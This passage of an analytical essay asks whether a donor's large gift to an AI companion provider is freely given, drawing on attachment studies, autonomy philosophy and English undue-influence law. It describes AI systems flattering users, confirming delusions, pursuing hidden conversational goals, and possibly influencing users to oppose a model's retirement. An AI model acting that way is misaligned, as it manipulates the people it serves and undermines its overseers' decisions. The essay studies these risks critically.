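Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. They usually go together, but in addiction people may want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people once a week how sad they were that their conversations had finished.

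At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people liked the distant versions more than they had at first. Sadness at parting rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones.

Kirk and colleagues reject the idea that this is just novelty wearing off, as it does even in good marriages, because the feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. That feeling ought to deepen as a relationship matures.

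Liking and wanting the AI both rose over time in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming.

They measured how much warmth added to that risk using the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more person to be affected, and it equals one divided by the difference in risk. The number was 23 for warm versions compared with distant ones (the match with the 23.0% is a coincidence), so warmth raised the share of people with the dependency-like pattern by about 4 percentage points. It was 11, or about 9 percentage points, for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version compared with people who discussed politics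 with a distant one. The second comparison is closer to how people use companions.

The researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, so the 23.0% is not a rate of addiction. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who was badly addicted. The researchers measured sadness with a single question asked four times, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access and feeling sad would be fairly normal.

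The lack of benefit is harder to dispute. After four weeks, questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, anxiety, depression and general wellbeing showed no detectable difference between users of the warm and distant versions. Warm versions improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points more than distant ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed personal problems ended with emotional health 0.06 of a standard deviation worse than people who discussed politics. That difference is tiny, and the researchers think it may have arisen because the political conversations helped rather than because the personal ones did harm.

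### What this means for a donor

People usually defend an extravagant purchase by saying that the buyer enjoys it. This defence doesn't work for a donor who wants her companion without much liking it. She may be paying mainly to avoid a loss, and the size of the payment would then be a poor measure of how much the companion benefits her.

But giving without enjoyment isn't necessarily unfree. A man may dread his Sunday visits to a father with dementia and still choose to pay for a better care home. He does so out of loyalty, and the decision is plainly his. The teacher might similarly feel that she had promised to look after her companion. It would be different if she said that she no longer enjoyed the conversations, wished she could stop, and was paying because she could not face the alternative. The first explanation gives a reason for the gift, while the second describes something closer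 to a compulsion. (Whether loyalty that the companion itself encouraged is really hers is a further question, about how preferences form.)

Sadness rose most when access was about to end, so the worst time for users to make a large financial decision is probably just after they learn that their companion will shut down. That is also when a provider could most easily ask them for money.

A waiting period might protect a donor from a persuasive stranger, but it would probably help less with a companion, because people in the trial grew sadder at parting over the weeks. If the teacher had waited a month while talking to the companion every evening, she might have been more attached by the end. It would be better to promise her first that the companion will keep running during the delay, whatever she decides, so that she isn't choosing under the threat of losing it.

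The finding on consciousness affects donors with moral reasons for giving. Someone persuaded by Shulman and Bostrom's argument will give a digital mind more weight if she thinks it more likely to have experiences. Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants still thought that AI was not truly conscious, but four weeks with a warm version moved their answers 4.93 points towards thinking that it was. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The warm and distant versions were the same model with different manners, so the participants had no better evidence of consciousness. A donor's moral reason may therefore come partly from the AI's conversational style. However, the shift is small, and people can reach the same belief by reading philosophy.

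All this is inference, because Kirk and colleagues did not measure gifts to an AI. They did have participants discuss donating part of a £5 bonus to charity each week, but they are reporting those results separately. In their preliminary study of 297 people, they asked how much participants would pay for a month's access, up to £30, but that payment would be a purchase rather than a gift.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. This was the closest the study came to measuring a gift. In the four-week trial, 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as among people who had had only one session, and those who stayed reported much more sadness (65.6 points against 35.9). Overall, warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than distant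 ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. A polite goodbye also takes only a few minutes, so it is a much smaller gift than £250,000.

### What companion users spend

Most companion users spend little, and they spend it on subscriptions. Nomi, a companion app, is free or costs up to $99 a year, according to The Banner's *Baltimore's Nomi wants to ease loneliness with AI companions*. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for extra features in 2025. It has about 20 million monthly users and earns about $30 million a year, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That is $1.50 per user per year, so the great majority must have paid nothing.

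People who subscribe pay more. The platform that ACF Investment Bank is trying to sell claims 1.4 million subscribers and $105 million in annual recurring revenue, or roughly $75 each per year, though nobody has published an audit of those figures. Tolan, a cartoon alien that listens to users' troubles, is more expensive. Its users pay from $10 to more than $200 a month, according to CzechCrunch's *Svěřují mu svá největší tajemství* ("They confide their greatest secrets to it").

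Even high spending is ambiguous evidence of attachment. The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) describes a married woman, Ayrin, who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona named Leo. FlowingData's *falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes the newspaper's later report that by the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT but still paying $200 a month for it. She had begun to develop feelings for a man she had met and may just not have got round to cancelling, so the payments may not be a case of wanting without liking.

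What users say about their motives can also mislead. In a Stanford survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, described by CzechCrunch, fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, yet more than half described the chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. If a solicitor asked a deeply attached donor whether she used the app for company, she could easily say no.

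A user who had given Character.AI a large sum outright to preserve a companion would probably have helped to pay the company's debts instead. In autumn 2026 its operator asked a Delaware court for protection from creditors, as Hospodářské noviny's *Týden s technologiemi* reported, and CzechCrunch adds that the service will close if nobody buys it.

### Joe Alary's project

The best-known case of heavy spending involved a hoped-for business rather than a gift. In 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Joe Alary, 57, and other outlets retold the story. According to Techlusive (2026), he turned to ChatGPT for comfort in late 2024, after his long friendship with a woman became strained. He customised it to be affectionate and admiring, named it AImee, and shared private emails and conversations with it. He came to believe he was building an emotionally intelligent companion that would make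 a multimillion-dollar business, and reportedly worked on it for almost 20 hours a day.

Alary maxed out his credit cards, spent heavily on equipment, and accepted money from investors. Professional programmers who reviewed the software found very little there. He later deleted AImee and their whole history. A Russian retelling, The Geek's *Мужчина поверил в отношения с нейросетью и потерял связь с реальностью* (roughly, "Man believed in a relationship with a neural network and lost touch with reality"), adds that he spent time in hospital, joined a support group and has since gone back to work.

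This case is weak evidence that people who love AI companions can't make free gifts. Alary was buying equipment for a venture that he expected to make him rich, and neither retelling mentions a payment to OpenAI beyond what he may have paid to use ChatGPT. He had also chosen AImee's admiring manner. He misjudged the prospects of a business, and his apparent loss of contact with reality would raise doubts about any large decision he made at the time, whoever the recipient was.

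The case does show that attachment can cost someone a lot of money even when nobody asks for it. The law on undoing gifts probably wouldn't help Alary much against a shop that sold him equipment at a fair price and knew nothing about AImee. If he had instead given the same money to a provider to keep AImee running, a court could at least have asked what the provider knew about his condition and how its product had affected him.

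Nobody knows how common such cases are. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a support group called the Human Line has around 200 members, some of whom have had unhealthy attachments to chatbots or breaks with reality. This shows that the problem is real, but support groups attract people who have been harmed, so we can't infer from this group what happens to the typical user.

### The case for supporting a companion

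Some users get real comfort from companions. The Boston Globe (2025) describes a woman named DiNello who told ChatGPT one night that she felt nobody wanted her anywhere. It replied kindly, made her laugh and urged her to contact her friends. She said it felt like something magical had come into her life, and she valued that it asked for nothing in return. A companion that asked for money would lose that appeal, but a user could still decide, without being asked, that the help had been worth paying for.

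Kirk and colleagues cite studies that report less loneliness, better mood and fewer suicidal thoughts among chatbot users, and other work that raises concerns about dependence. Their null result doesn't refute the positive studies. They recruited a cross-section of British adults and assigned them a chatbot, whereas DiNello sought one out when she was desperate. An average over people who mostly didn't need a companion could hide a large benefit to a few who did. It could also hide harm to a few, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge.

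Someone could give money for an AI companion's upkeep without holding any false beliefs, even if the companion feels nothing and the gift does it no good. People pay to restore a grandfather's boat or tend a grave because these things matter in their lives, and they needn't believe that the boat or the dead will notice. A person whom a companion has helped through two bad years could value it in the same way. If the companion does have interests, that person has a further reason to support it.

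This argument works best when the money goes towards what the donor loves and the recipient did not encourage that love to get the money. In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, lilyofarrell interviewed a woman who lost her AI boyfriend, Barry, when an update changed how the chatbot behaved. She built a new platform to keep him. Many people would think it unwise to sacrifice so much for an AI companion, but she did so after the original provider had taken away what she loved, and her effort went into something she had built herself. It is hard to see whom a court would blame for influencing her.

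It is more doubtful that the retired teacher gave her £250,000 freely. Her love may be just as sincere as that of the woman who saved Barry, but the company that received the money helped produce that love by creating the companion's manner, and it can take the companion from her by switching it off.

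## If an AI has shaped what a donor wants, is the choice still the donor's own?

Suppose the retired teacher's companion changed what she cares about as well as whom she loves. Before she used the companion, she had no interest in AI welfare and would have laughed at the idea of spending money on it. Two years later she believes wholeheartedly that digital minds deserve support, and she gives the provider £250,000 for that reason. The companion has not lied to her or threatened her, and she doesn't regret the gift.

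Persuasion often changes a choice without changing the wants behind it. For example, a donor who already wants to support digital minds may give sooner if a companion tells her that a fund closes on Friday. The teacher, however, would not have wanted to make this gift without the companion.

Some new wants are old values combined with new beliefs. If the teacher had always hated cruelty to animals, and the companion convinced her that AI systems can suffer, she would still be acting on that hatred. The main question would be whether she had good grounds for her new belief. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth can slightly strengthen this belief without providing any evidence for it. A concern for digital minds that did not grow out of anything she cared about before is harder to judge, so this section assumes that hers did not.

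Philosophers treat this as a problem about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes an autonomous person as one who governs herself, following desires and considerations that don't simply come from outside. Since every desire has some outside cause, philosophers disagree about which causes make a desire less the person's own.

### Does she endorse the want?

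Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, approaches the question through a person's attitude to her own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt focuses on second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act.

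Frankfurt compares three drug addicts, all with cravings they can't resist. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this willing addict takes the drug freely. His will is not free, because the craving would have won even if he had hated it, but he has made that will his own by wanting the craving to win.

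This explains fairly well what is wrong when a user pays for a companion she wishes she could give up. She resembles the unwilling addict. The teacher wants to give and is glad that she wants to, so by Frankfurt's test she gives freely. Her will is also free if she could have dropped the desire if she had turned against it.

In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. By the same reasoning, the teacher and the provider could both be fully responsible for the gift. Her endorsement might therefore show that the gift was her own act without showing that the provider should keep the money.

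### Could someone have planted the endorsement?

Taylor Cyr describes a common objection to Frankfurt. Suppose brainwashers have recently convinced a man that a terrible crime is the best thing he could do. He might want to commit it and want that desire to move him, which is all Frankfurt requires, yet he hardly seems free.

Alfred Mele's best-known version, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), involves two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day because she loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after thinking carefully about her life, values many other things more. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up eager to work like Ann and, on reflection, approves of this eagerness. The two women now have much the same values and attitudes, but only Ann seems to be running her own life. Since the difference lies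 in their pasts, endorsing one's values can't be enough to make one's life one's own.

The teacher's case is less extreme than Beth's. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) distinguishes what happens to Beth from everyday manipulation, which deceives people or plays on their emotions. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess her values, whereas the teacher had two years to think, argue back or stop. Mele's example refutes the claim that endorsing a want is enough to make it one's own, but it doesn't show that the teacher's want is not her own.

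An AI could make this distinction harder to draw. *New circumstances, new values?*, a forum post, observes that people accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation but generally disapprove of brainwashing. These attitudes are compatible because no human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talk. If an AI could, the same conversation would be both a friendly chat and a brainwashing. Current systems seem far from this. The shifts in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured were modest and mostly faded within months, but nobody has measured how two years of daily conversation with an AI affects a person's values.

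### Would she accept how the want arose?

Some philosophers respond to cases like Beth's by making autonomy depend on a person's history as well as her present state of mind. As Mogensen puts it in *Once More Without Feeling*, they hold that her history must be free of certain kinds of manipulation for her to be autonomous.

John Christman developed one such theory in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He accepts that nobody is self-made, so he asks how the person regards the process that made her. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which amount to this:

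1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To apply this test to the teacher, somebody would have to show her how the companion influenced her. Suppose the transcripts reveal that it praised her whenever she worried about AI systems and changed the subject whenever she had doubts. Her desire fails the test if she would have stopped this had she noticed. It passes if she wouldn't have minded and the companion has not damaged her ability to judge.

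That proviso matters because, after two years of agreeable conversation, she might approve of the companion's methods only because they worked on her. Christman raises this problem against a rival theory, noting that conditioning could be strong enough for someone to keep identifying with a desire even after learning its source. His second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but to apply it we need to know which influences inhibit reflection. Brainwashing surely does and an honest argument doesn't, but it's unclear whether daily praise does.

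Christman (1993) admits two further problems in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele. First, irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done in a hypothetical situation. The teacher might react differently, for example, if she heard about the transcripts from her son instead of from a friend. Second, people can value something but hate how they acquired it, like Christman's pianist, who loves playing but loathed his piano teacher's methods. The retired teacher could likewise be furious with the provider, spend a month reading the critics of AI welfare, and still conclude that digital minds matter. It would then be odd to tell her that this concern isn't her own.

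### Is she making the best of what she has?

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about wants that come from a lack of options, which he calls adaptive preferences. In the fable, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People form these preferences without noticing, unlike someone who deliberately teaches herself to be content, or someone who has tried the alternatives and learned what she likes. Elster suggests checking whether the person was free to do otherwise. If the fox could have had the grapes and still refused them, he did not dislike them just because they were out of reach.

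Suppose the teacher's friends had died, her son had moved abroad, and the companion was her only company. She would find it comforting to decide that digital minds matter as much as people do. If a neighbour then began to visit every day and her interest in AI welfare faded, that interest was probably an adaptive preference, which could have formed without any persuasion from the companion.

Elster's idea can't be a complete test of whether a want is a person's own, because people adapt to misfortune all the time. Someone who loses her sight may come to love music she used to ignore, and it would be insulting to say this love is not her own. But the idea can help a donor's adviser notice something they could easily miss by looking only at what the AI did.

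### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the four approaches to different ways the teacher's concern could have developed. She endorses the gift in every case and has plenty of human company in all but the last.

| How she came to care | Frankfurt | Christman | Mele's cases | Elster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion argued openly, and she also read its critics | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
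| It praised her concern and deflected her doubts, and she is appalled to learn this | Hers | Not hers | Unclear | Hers |
| It did the same, but she doesn't mind | Hers | Hers, if she can still judge clearly | Unclear | Hers |
| It was her only company, and her concern fades once a neighbour starts to visit | Hers when she gave | Unclear | Hers | Not hers |

Frankfurt's test never rejects what the donor wants, which protects her from relatives who simply dislike how she spends her money. But the more completely an AI companion converts her, the more easily she passes the test.

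Under Christman's test, the same treatment can leave the teacher's choice autonomous or not, depending on whether she minds it. Christman accepts this. He argues that however strange a process is, we can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices to come about that way, and it would be wrong to call her unfree. This is plausible as an account of autonomy, but anyone who objects to the companion's conduct even if the teacher doesn't mind needs a standard for the conduct itself.

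For a large gift, Christman's question seems the most useful addition to Frankfurt's, because an adviser can put it to the donor by showing her the record before she makes the gift. Her answer gives her a reason to go ahead or stop.

### Do AI systems change what people value?

The largest relevant study is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit her values.

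A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating each conversation from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, or been "actualised", such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude wrote.

| Form | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|
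| Reality distortion | The AI could distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over value-laden decisions or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for technical work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority.

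Sharma and colleagues detected no actualised distortion of values, but their method could hardly have detected it in someone like the teacher, because it relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. A person whose values have changed completely has nothing to regret, which is Beth's problem again. The researchers warn that finding no cases does not show that there were none. They also report that in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with signs of actualised value distortion were rated well below average, so some such conversations apparently did occur.

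Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. A donor's satisfaction with her AI companion is therefore poor evidence that it has not changed her values.

One group of about fifty conversations comes close to the subject of gifts. The users had come to believe elaborate theories about topics including AI consciousness and corporate abuse. Some lost money or damaged relationships, and most went on believing. Such beliefs usually started with the user. In the conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, most often a user brought an idea, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user built on it. If the teacher's case was similar, her concern for digital minds may have begun as her own passing thought, which the companion then enlarged.

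The measurements are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and the researchers report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person's values over two years. Claude is a general assistant, so the rates could be quite different for a companion app.

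Experiments give better evidence about cause. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a live study that randomly assigned 800 people to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version treated the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and unacceptable. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary of the work, flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

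The experiment compared the flattering AI with one that condemned the user, so some of the difference may have come from the condemnation. The flattering AI was the more realistic of the two, since Cheng and colleagues found that commercial models endorsed users' actions at similar rates. The experiment suggests that an agreeable AI can affect what people intend to do about a quarrel they already have. It doesn't show that an AI can make someone care about a new cause.

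### Parents, teachers and friends

One reply is that other people shape everyone's wants. A boy supports his father's football club, and a girl becomes a chemist because a teacher inspired her. If the donor's concern for digital minds is not her own because an AI companion produced it, then hardly any of our wants are our own. A critic has to identify a relevant difference between the companion's influence and a parent's.

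Whether someone intended to shape a person's values doesn't seem to settle whether those values are her own. Parents often shape their children's values on purpose, for example by raising them in a religion, and a want can seem alien even when nobody intended it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* names natural forces as the usual difficulty for theories that explain a victim's lack of freedom by pointing to the manipulator. If a lightning strike had given Beth her new values overnight, she would be no more in charge of her life than if the dean had arranged the change.

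A provider may have no plan to change anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues studied a preference model, which scores replies during training by how much people would like them. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment. Selecting replies this way made little difference to how often the chosen reply took over, so it neither encouraged the behavior nor reliably discouraged it. The provider's intention therefore matters more to how much we blame the provider than to whether the donor's want is their own.

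Concealment seems more important, because people can't resist an influence they don't know about. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) come close to applying Christman's test in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day, which had undisclosed goals for each conversation. The researchers then interviewed them and revealed Day's instructions, its goals and the profiles it had built of them. Some participants felt empowered by the disclosure, while others were disenchanted and felt that Day had been controlling them.

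This small study looked at who controls a conversation and did not test whether Day had changed anyone's values. But it does suggest that people differ in what they will accept, so we can't assume that a donor would or wouldn't have minded. Parents also hide their motives. A daughter's love of art is still her own even if her father praised her drawings partly to keep her away from video games.

If someone profits from a donor's want, that is a reason to look closely at how the want arose, but it doesn't by itself show that they shaped the want or that the donor is unfree. A good parent wants the child to do well, whereas the provider gets £250,000. But universities also spend three or four years making students fond of them and later ring up to ask for donations, and we don't usually think that graduates who give are unfree. Elster points out that when poor people resign themselves to their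 lot, this suits their rulers, but it doesn't follow that the rulers caused it.

The most persuasive difference from an ordinary upbringing is that the donor lacks competing influences. A child hears from parents, teachers, friends and rivals who disagree with one another, and most teenagers for a time reject what they learned at home. This lets people compare values and drop some. When parents cut a child off from everyone else, as in some closed sects, we start to doubt that the resulting beliefs are the child's own.

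People are free to leave an AI companion, but it may make other people less appealing to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on research that included weekly follow-ups with people who were each given a particular chatbot. If this is right, a flattering companion may weaken competing influences. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the users who relied heavily on Claude had no working human support, though most had some. It is unclear how often the AI caused the isolation, since lonely people are more likely to seek one out.

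So it matters a great deal whether the teacher discussed digital minds with anyone who disagreed. If she argued about them with her son every Sunday for a year and still wanted to give, her concern has survived the sort of test that most people's values go through. If she discussed them only with the companion, she may never have had a real chance to reject that concern.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

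The campaign to save GPT-4o seems at first to be an example of a model making people want it to survive. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Protests led the company to restore it temporarily for paying users, but in early 2026 OpenAI announced that developers would also lose access that February. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users posting under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless".

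The campaigners' wishes are fairly well documented. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. About 11% were about organising the campaign, and 9% about what made the model distinctive. Users also discussed practical matters such as notice periods and whether the replacement was ready.

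Many users wanted to keep the model for reasons other than love. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. One complained that losing it without notice hurt business. Others wrote as though OpenAI had taken away a trusted colleague.

There is much less evidence that GPT-4o induced these wants. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its retirement. The paper also suggests that the campaign can be read as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That may be true of some users, but it fits poorly with those who complained about the effect on their work. The paper adds that no known published study had measured the claims behind the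 debate.

People also protest the loss of products that can't persuade them. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers made it bring back the old one. To show that GPT-4o shaped its users' wish to keep it, researchers would have to compare similar people they had assigned to different models, or find conversations in which it encouraged users to resist its retirement before they had thought of it themselves. Posts that people wrote after losing the model can't show what they wanted before they used it.

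The campaign also opposed OpenAI's decision, so it is a poor example of a company cultivating a desire in its users for its own profit. It would have been a better example if OpenAI had asked the same users to pay for the model's upkeep. The best evidence of how their devotion arose would then have been years of chat logs, held by the company asking for the money.

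## When does influence over a donor become undue influence?

A philosopher who doubts the retired teacher's gift asks whether the desire behind it is her own, while an English judge would ask how she came to form the intention to give. Lord Eldon asked the second question in *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), in which a widow had given land to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Even her knowing exactly what she was doing would not have answered it. A court may therefore order a recipient to return a gift that the donor meant wholeheartedly. Applying this law to the teacher's companion is still an argument by analogy.

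The leading modern authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001). The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, accepted that people try to influence each other all the time, and that the law limits only the means they may use. The law disregards consent obtained in a way that means it "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people acquire and use influence in too many ways.

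### How the presumption works

A claimant can prove actual undue influence by showing that somebody used improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. She doesn't also have to show that the transaction was bad for her. But influence often leaves no such evidence. A woman who has left every financial decision to her husband for thirty years may sign whatever he puts in front of her. Presumed undue influence deals with relationships like this, and a claim based on it goes through four steps:

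1. The claimant proves that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her.
2. She proves that the transaction calls for an explanation. In the case of a gift, this means that it is too large for "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives" to account for it.
3. The court can then infer that the other party abused his influence, unless he produces evidence that he did not.
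4. He tries to rebut the inference by showing that she acted freely. The worse the transaction was for her, the better his explanation has to be.

In a few relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and guardian and ward, the law presumes that the stronger party has influence and doesn't let them deny it. The claimant still has to show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, every Christmas present from a child to a parent would be suspect. Marriage is not among these relationships, because it isn't strange for a wife to give her husband a lot of money out of affection.

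Outside these relationships, the claimant has to prove the influence. The House of Lords refused to adopt a single test for it. Judges have used words such as trust, reliance, dependence, vulnerability, ascendancy and control, and Lord Nicholls thought each was useful but none covered every case. This flexibility is the main reason to think the doctrine could extend to AI companions.

### Mrs Lyon and the medium

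Shortly before Jane Lyon's husband died in 1859, he told her they would meet again in seven years. According to The Spectator's account of what both sides seemed to admit, she took this as a warning that she would die by then. When the seven years were up, somebody told her she need not die, because her husband would come to her if she became a spiritualist. She then approached Daniel Home, a famous medium.

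Within days of meeting Home in October 1866, Mrs Lyon, who was about 75, adopted him as her son and transferred £24,000 to him. She believed that her husband had told her through Home that he wanted this. She soon made a will in Home's favour, gave him another £6,000, and settled on him a further £30,000 that he would receive when she died. The following year she changed her mind and sued. *Spirit-Rapping Extraordinary*, a newspaper report of the opening of the trial in April 1868, puts her claim at £60,000. The Spectator's figure of £30,000 may leave out the half that Home would receive only at her death.

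In *Lyon v Home* (1868), Mrs Lyon won even though Vice-Chancellor Giffard thought her a very unreliable witness. Her relationship with Home implied that he had influence over her, so he had to prove that the gifts were her own free and well-understood acts, and he could not. The judge also called spiritualism mischievous nonsense, but he could have reached the same result without saying so, because even if a spirit had been speaking, Mrs Lyon could hear it only through Home, who was getting the money.

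### Miss Allcard's vows

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is a harder case because nobody seems to have behaved badly. Mary Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and took vows of poverty and obedience. Over the next few years she gave its superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000 in money and railway stock. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Spectator, reporting the first trial, noted evidence that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

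She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 for the stock that the sisterhood still held, worth about £1,700. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Lindley found no unfair influence except what inevitably came with her training, promise and vows. He thought she had given out of enthusiastic devotion. Even so, he held that she could originally have undone the gifts. No independent person had told her that her promise wasn't legally binding or that she would lose the money if she left, and he could not say what she would have done if somebody had.

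This reasoning is relevant to a donor whose values changed while she was using an AI companion. It lets a court accept that her devotion is sincere, that nobody deceived her and that she would have defended the gift at the time, and still find that she lacked a proper chance to consider it independently.

But Miss Allcard lost because two of the three judges held that she had waited too long to sue after leaving the sisterhood, when she was free of its influence and able to consult a solicitor. The third, Lord Justice Cotton, would have let her recover the remaining stock. The judges also thought she couldn't reclaim money the sisterhood had already spent on charitable work she supported as a member.

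Both points could hurt the retired teacher's claim. While she talks to the companion every evening, its influence arguably continues, so the delay should not count against her. If she stops using it, or the provider shuts it down, she ought to act promptly. And if the provider has spent £100,000 of her money on servers to keep the companion running, as she wanted, it could argue that she can recover at most the other £150,000.

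### Henry Morley's travelling companion

In *Morley v Loughnan* (1893), the executors of Henry Morley, a rich man with epilepsy, sued his paid companion, William Loughnan. Morley's father had hired Loughnan, a former curate with no money, to travel with his son. Loughnan converted Morley to his own strict branch of the Plymouth Brethren, a Protestant sect. Morley lived with Loughnan's family from 1883 until he killed himself in 1891.

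During those years he gave Loughnan about £140,000, including £2,500 in the first year and £65,000 in the last thirteen months. Loughnan regulated Morley's food and medicine, drafted some of his letters, and persuaded a woman Morley was fond of to stop seeing him. He also asked a bank to keep identifying marks off the cheques. Mr Justice Wright found actual undue influence. In his view, Loughnan had built up his ascendancy to get the money and had used religion as a cover. The judge did not need to rely on the presumption, although he had no doubt it would have applied.

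Morley usually praised Loughnan, but he sometimes had doubts when they were apart, and these disappeared when Loughnan came back. The judge saw this as strong evidence of Loughnan's hold over him. His reasoning suggests a practical test for AI companions. An adviser could ask the teacher to spend a few weeks without the companion and see whether she still wants to give. She might change her mind for reasons unrelated to the companion's influence, and the break itself might distress her. But if she still wanted to give afterwards, that would be better evidence of independence than anything she said on an evening when she was using the companion.

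The judge had another reason for ordering the return of £50,000 that Morley gave shortly before his death. Loughnan had admitted that this money was for religious work, so he could not keep it for himself, even though Morley had not created a formal trust. A provider that asks for money to keep a companion running and then spends it on advertising could face a similar argument.

### Dennis Pritler's neighbour

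The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) is the closest case to the teacher's in its circumstances and the amounts of money involved. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher who lived alone and had no children. In 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him clinging to railings outside a supermarket and helped him home. She started doing his shopping and keeping him company, and after he spent three months in hospital she gave him two meals a day.

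Pritler told her several times that he wanted her to have his savings. She said nothing, thinking he was just being kind. In September 1999, on the evening he went back into hospital, he told her where to find his investment papers and asked her to cash everything in and keep the money. She and her son, who worked for a bank, did so, and she received £297,005. Pritler died in November without a will, and a cousin sued on behalf of his estate.

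The trial judge believed Osborn. He found that she was fond of Pritler, that she had never suggested the gift, and that Pritler had thought about it for almost a year because he wanted to help her leave an unhappy marriage. The Court of Appeal accepted that the money was a gift but ordered her to return it. She had conceded that Pritler trusted her and that a gift of this size needed explaining, so the presumption of undue influence applied. To rebut it, she had to prove that he gave the money only after "full, free and informed thought".

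She couldn't do this, because Pritler had received no advice from anyone, and nobody had told him how much he was giving away or what the consequences would be. The gift was nearly 92% of his savings and other liquid assets. It left him with about £27,000 in cash, a house worth £130,000 and a pension. Cashing in the investments also exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000.

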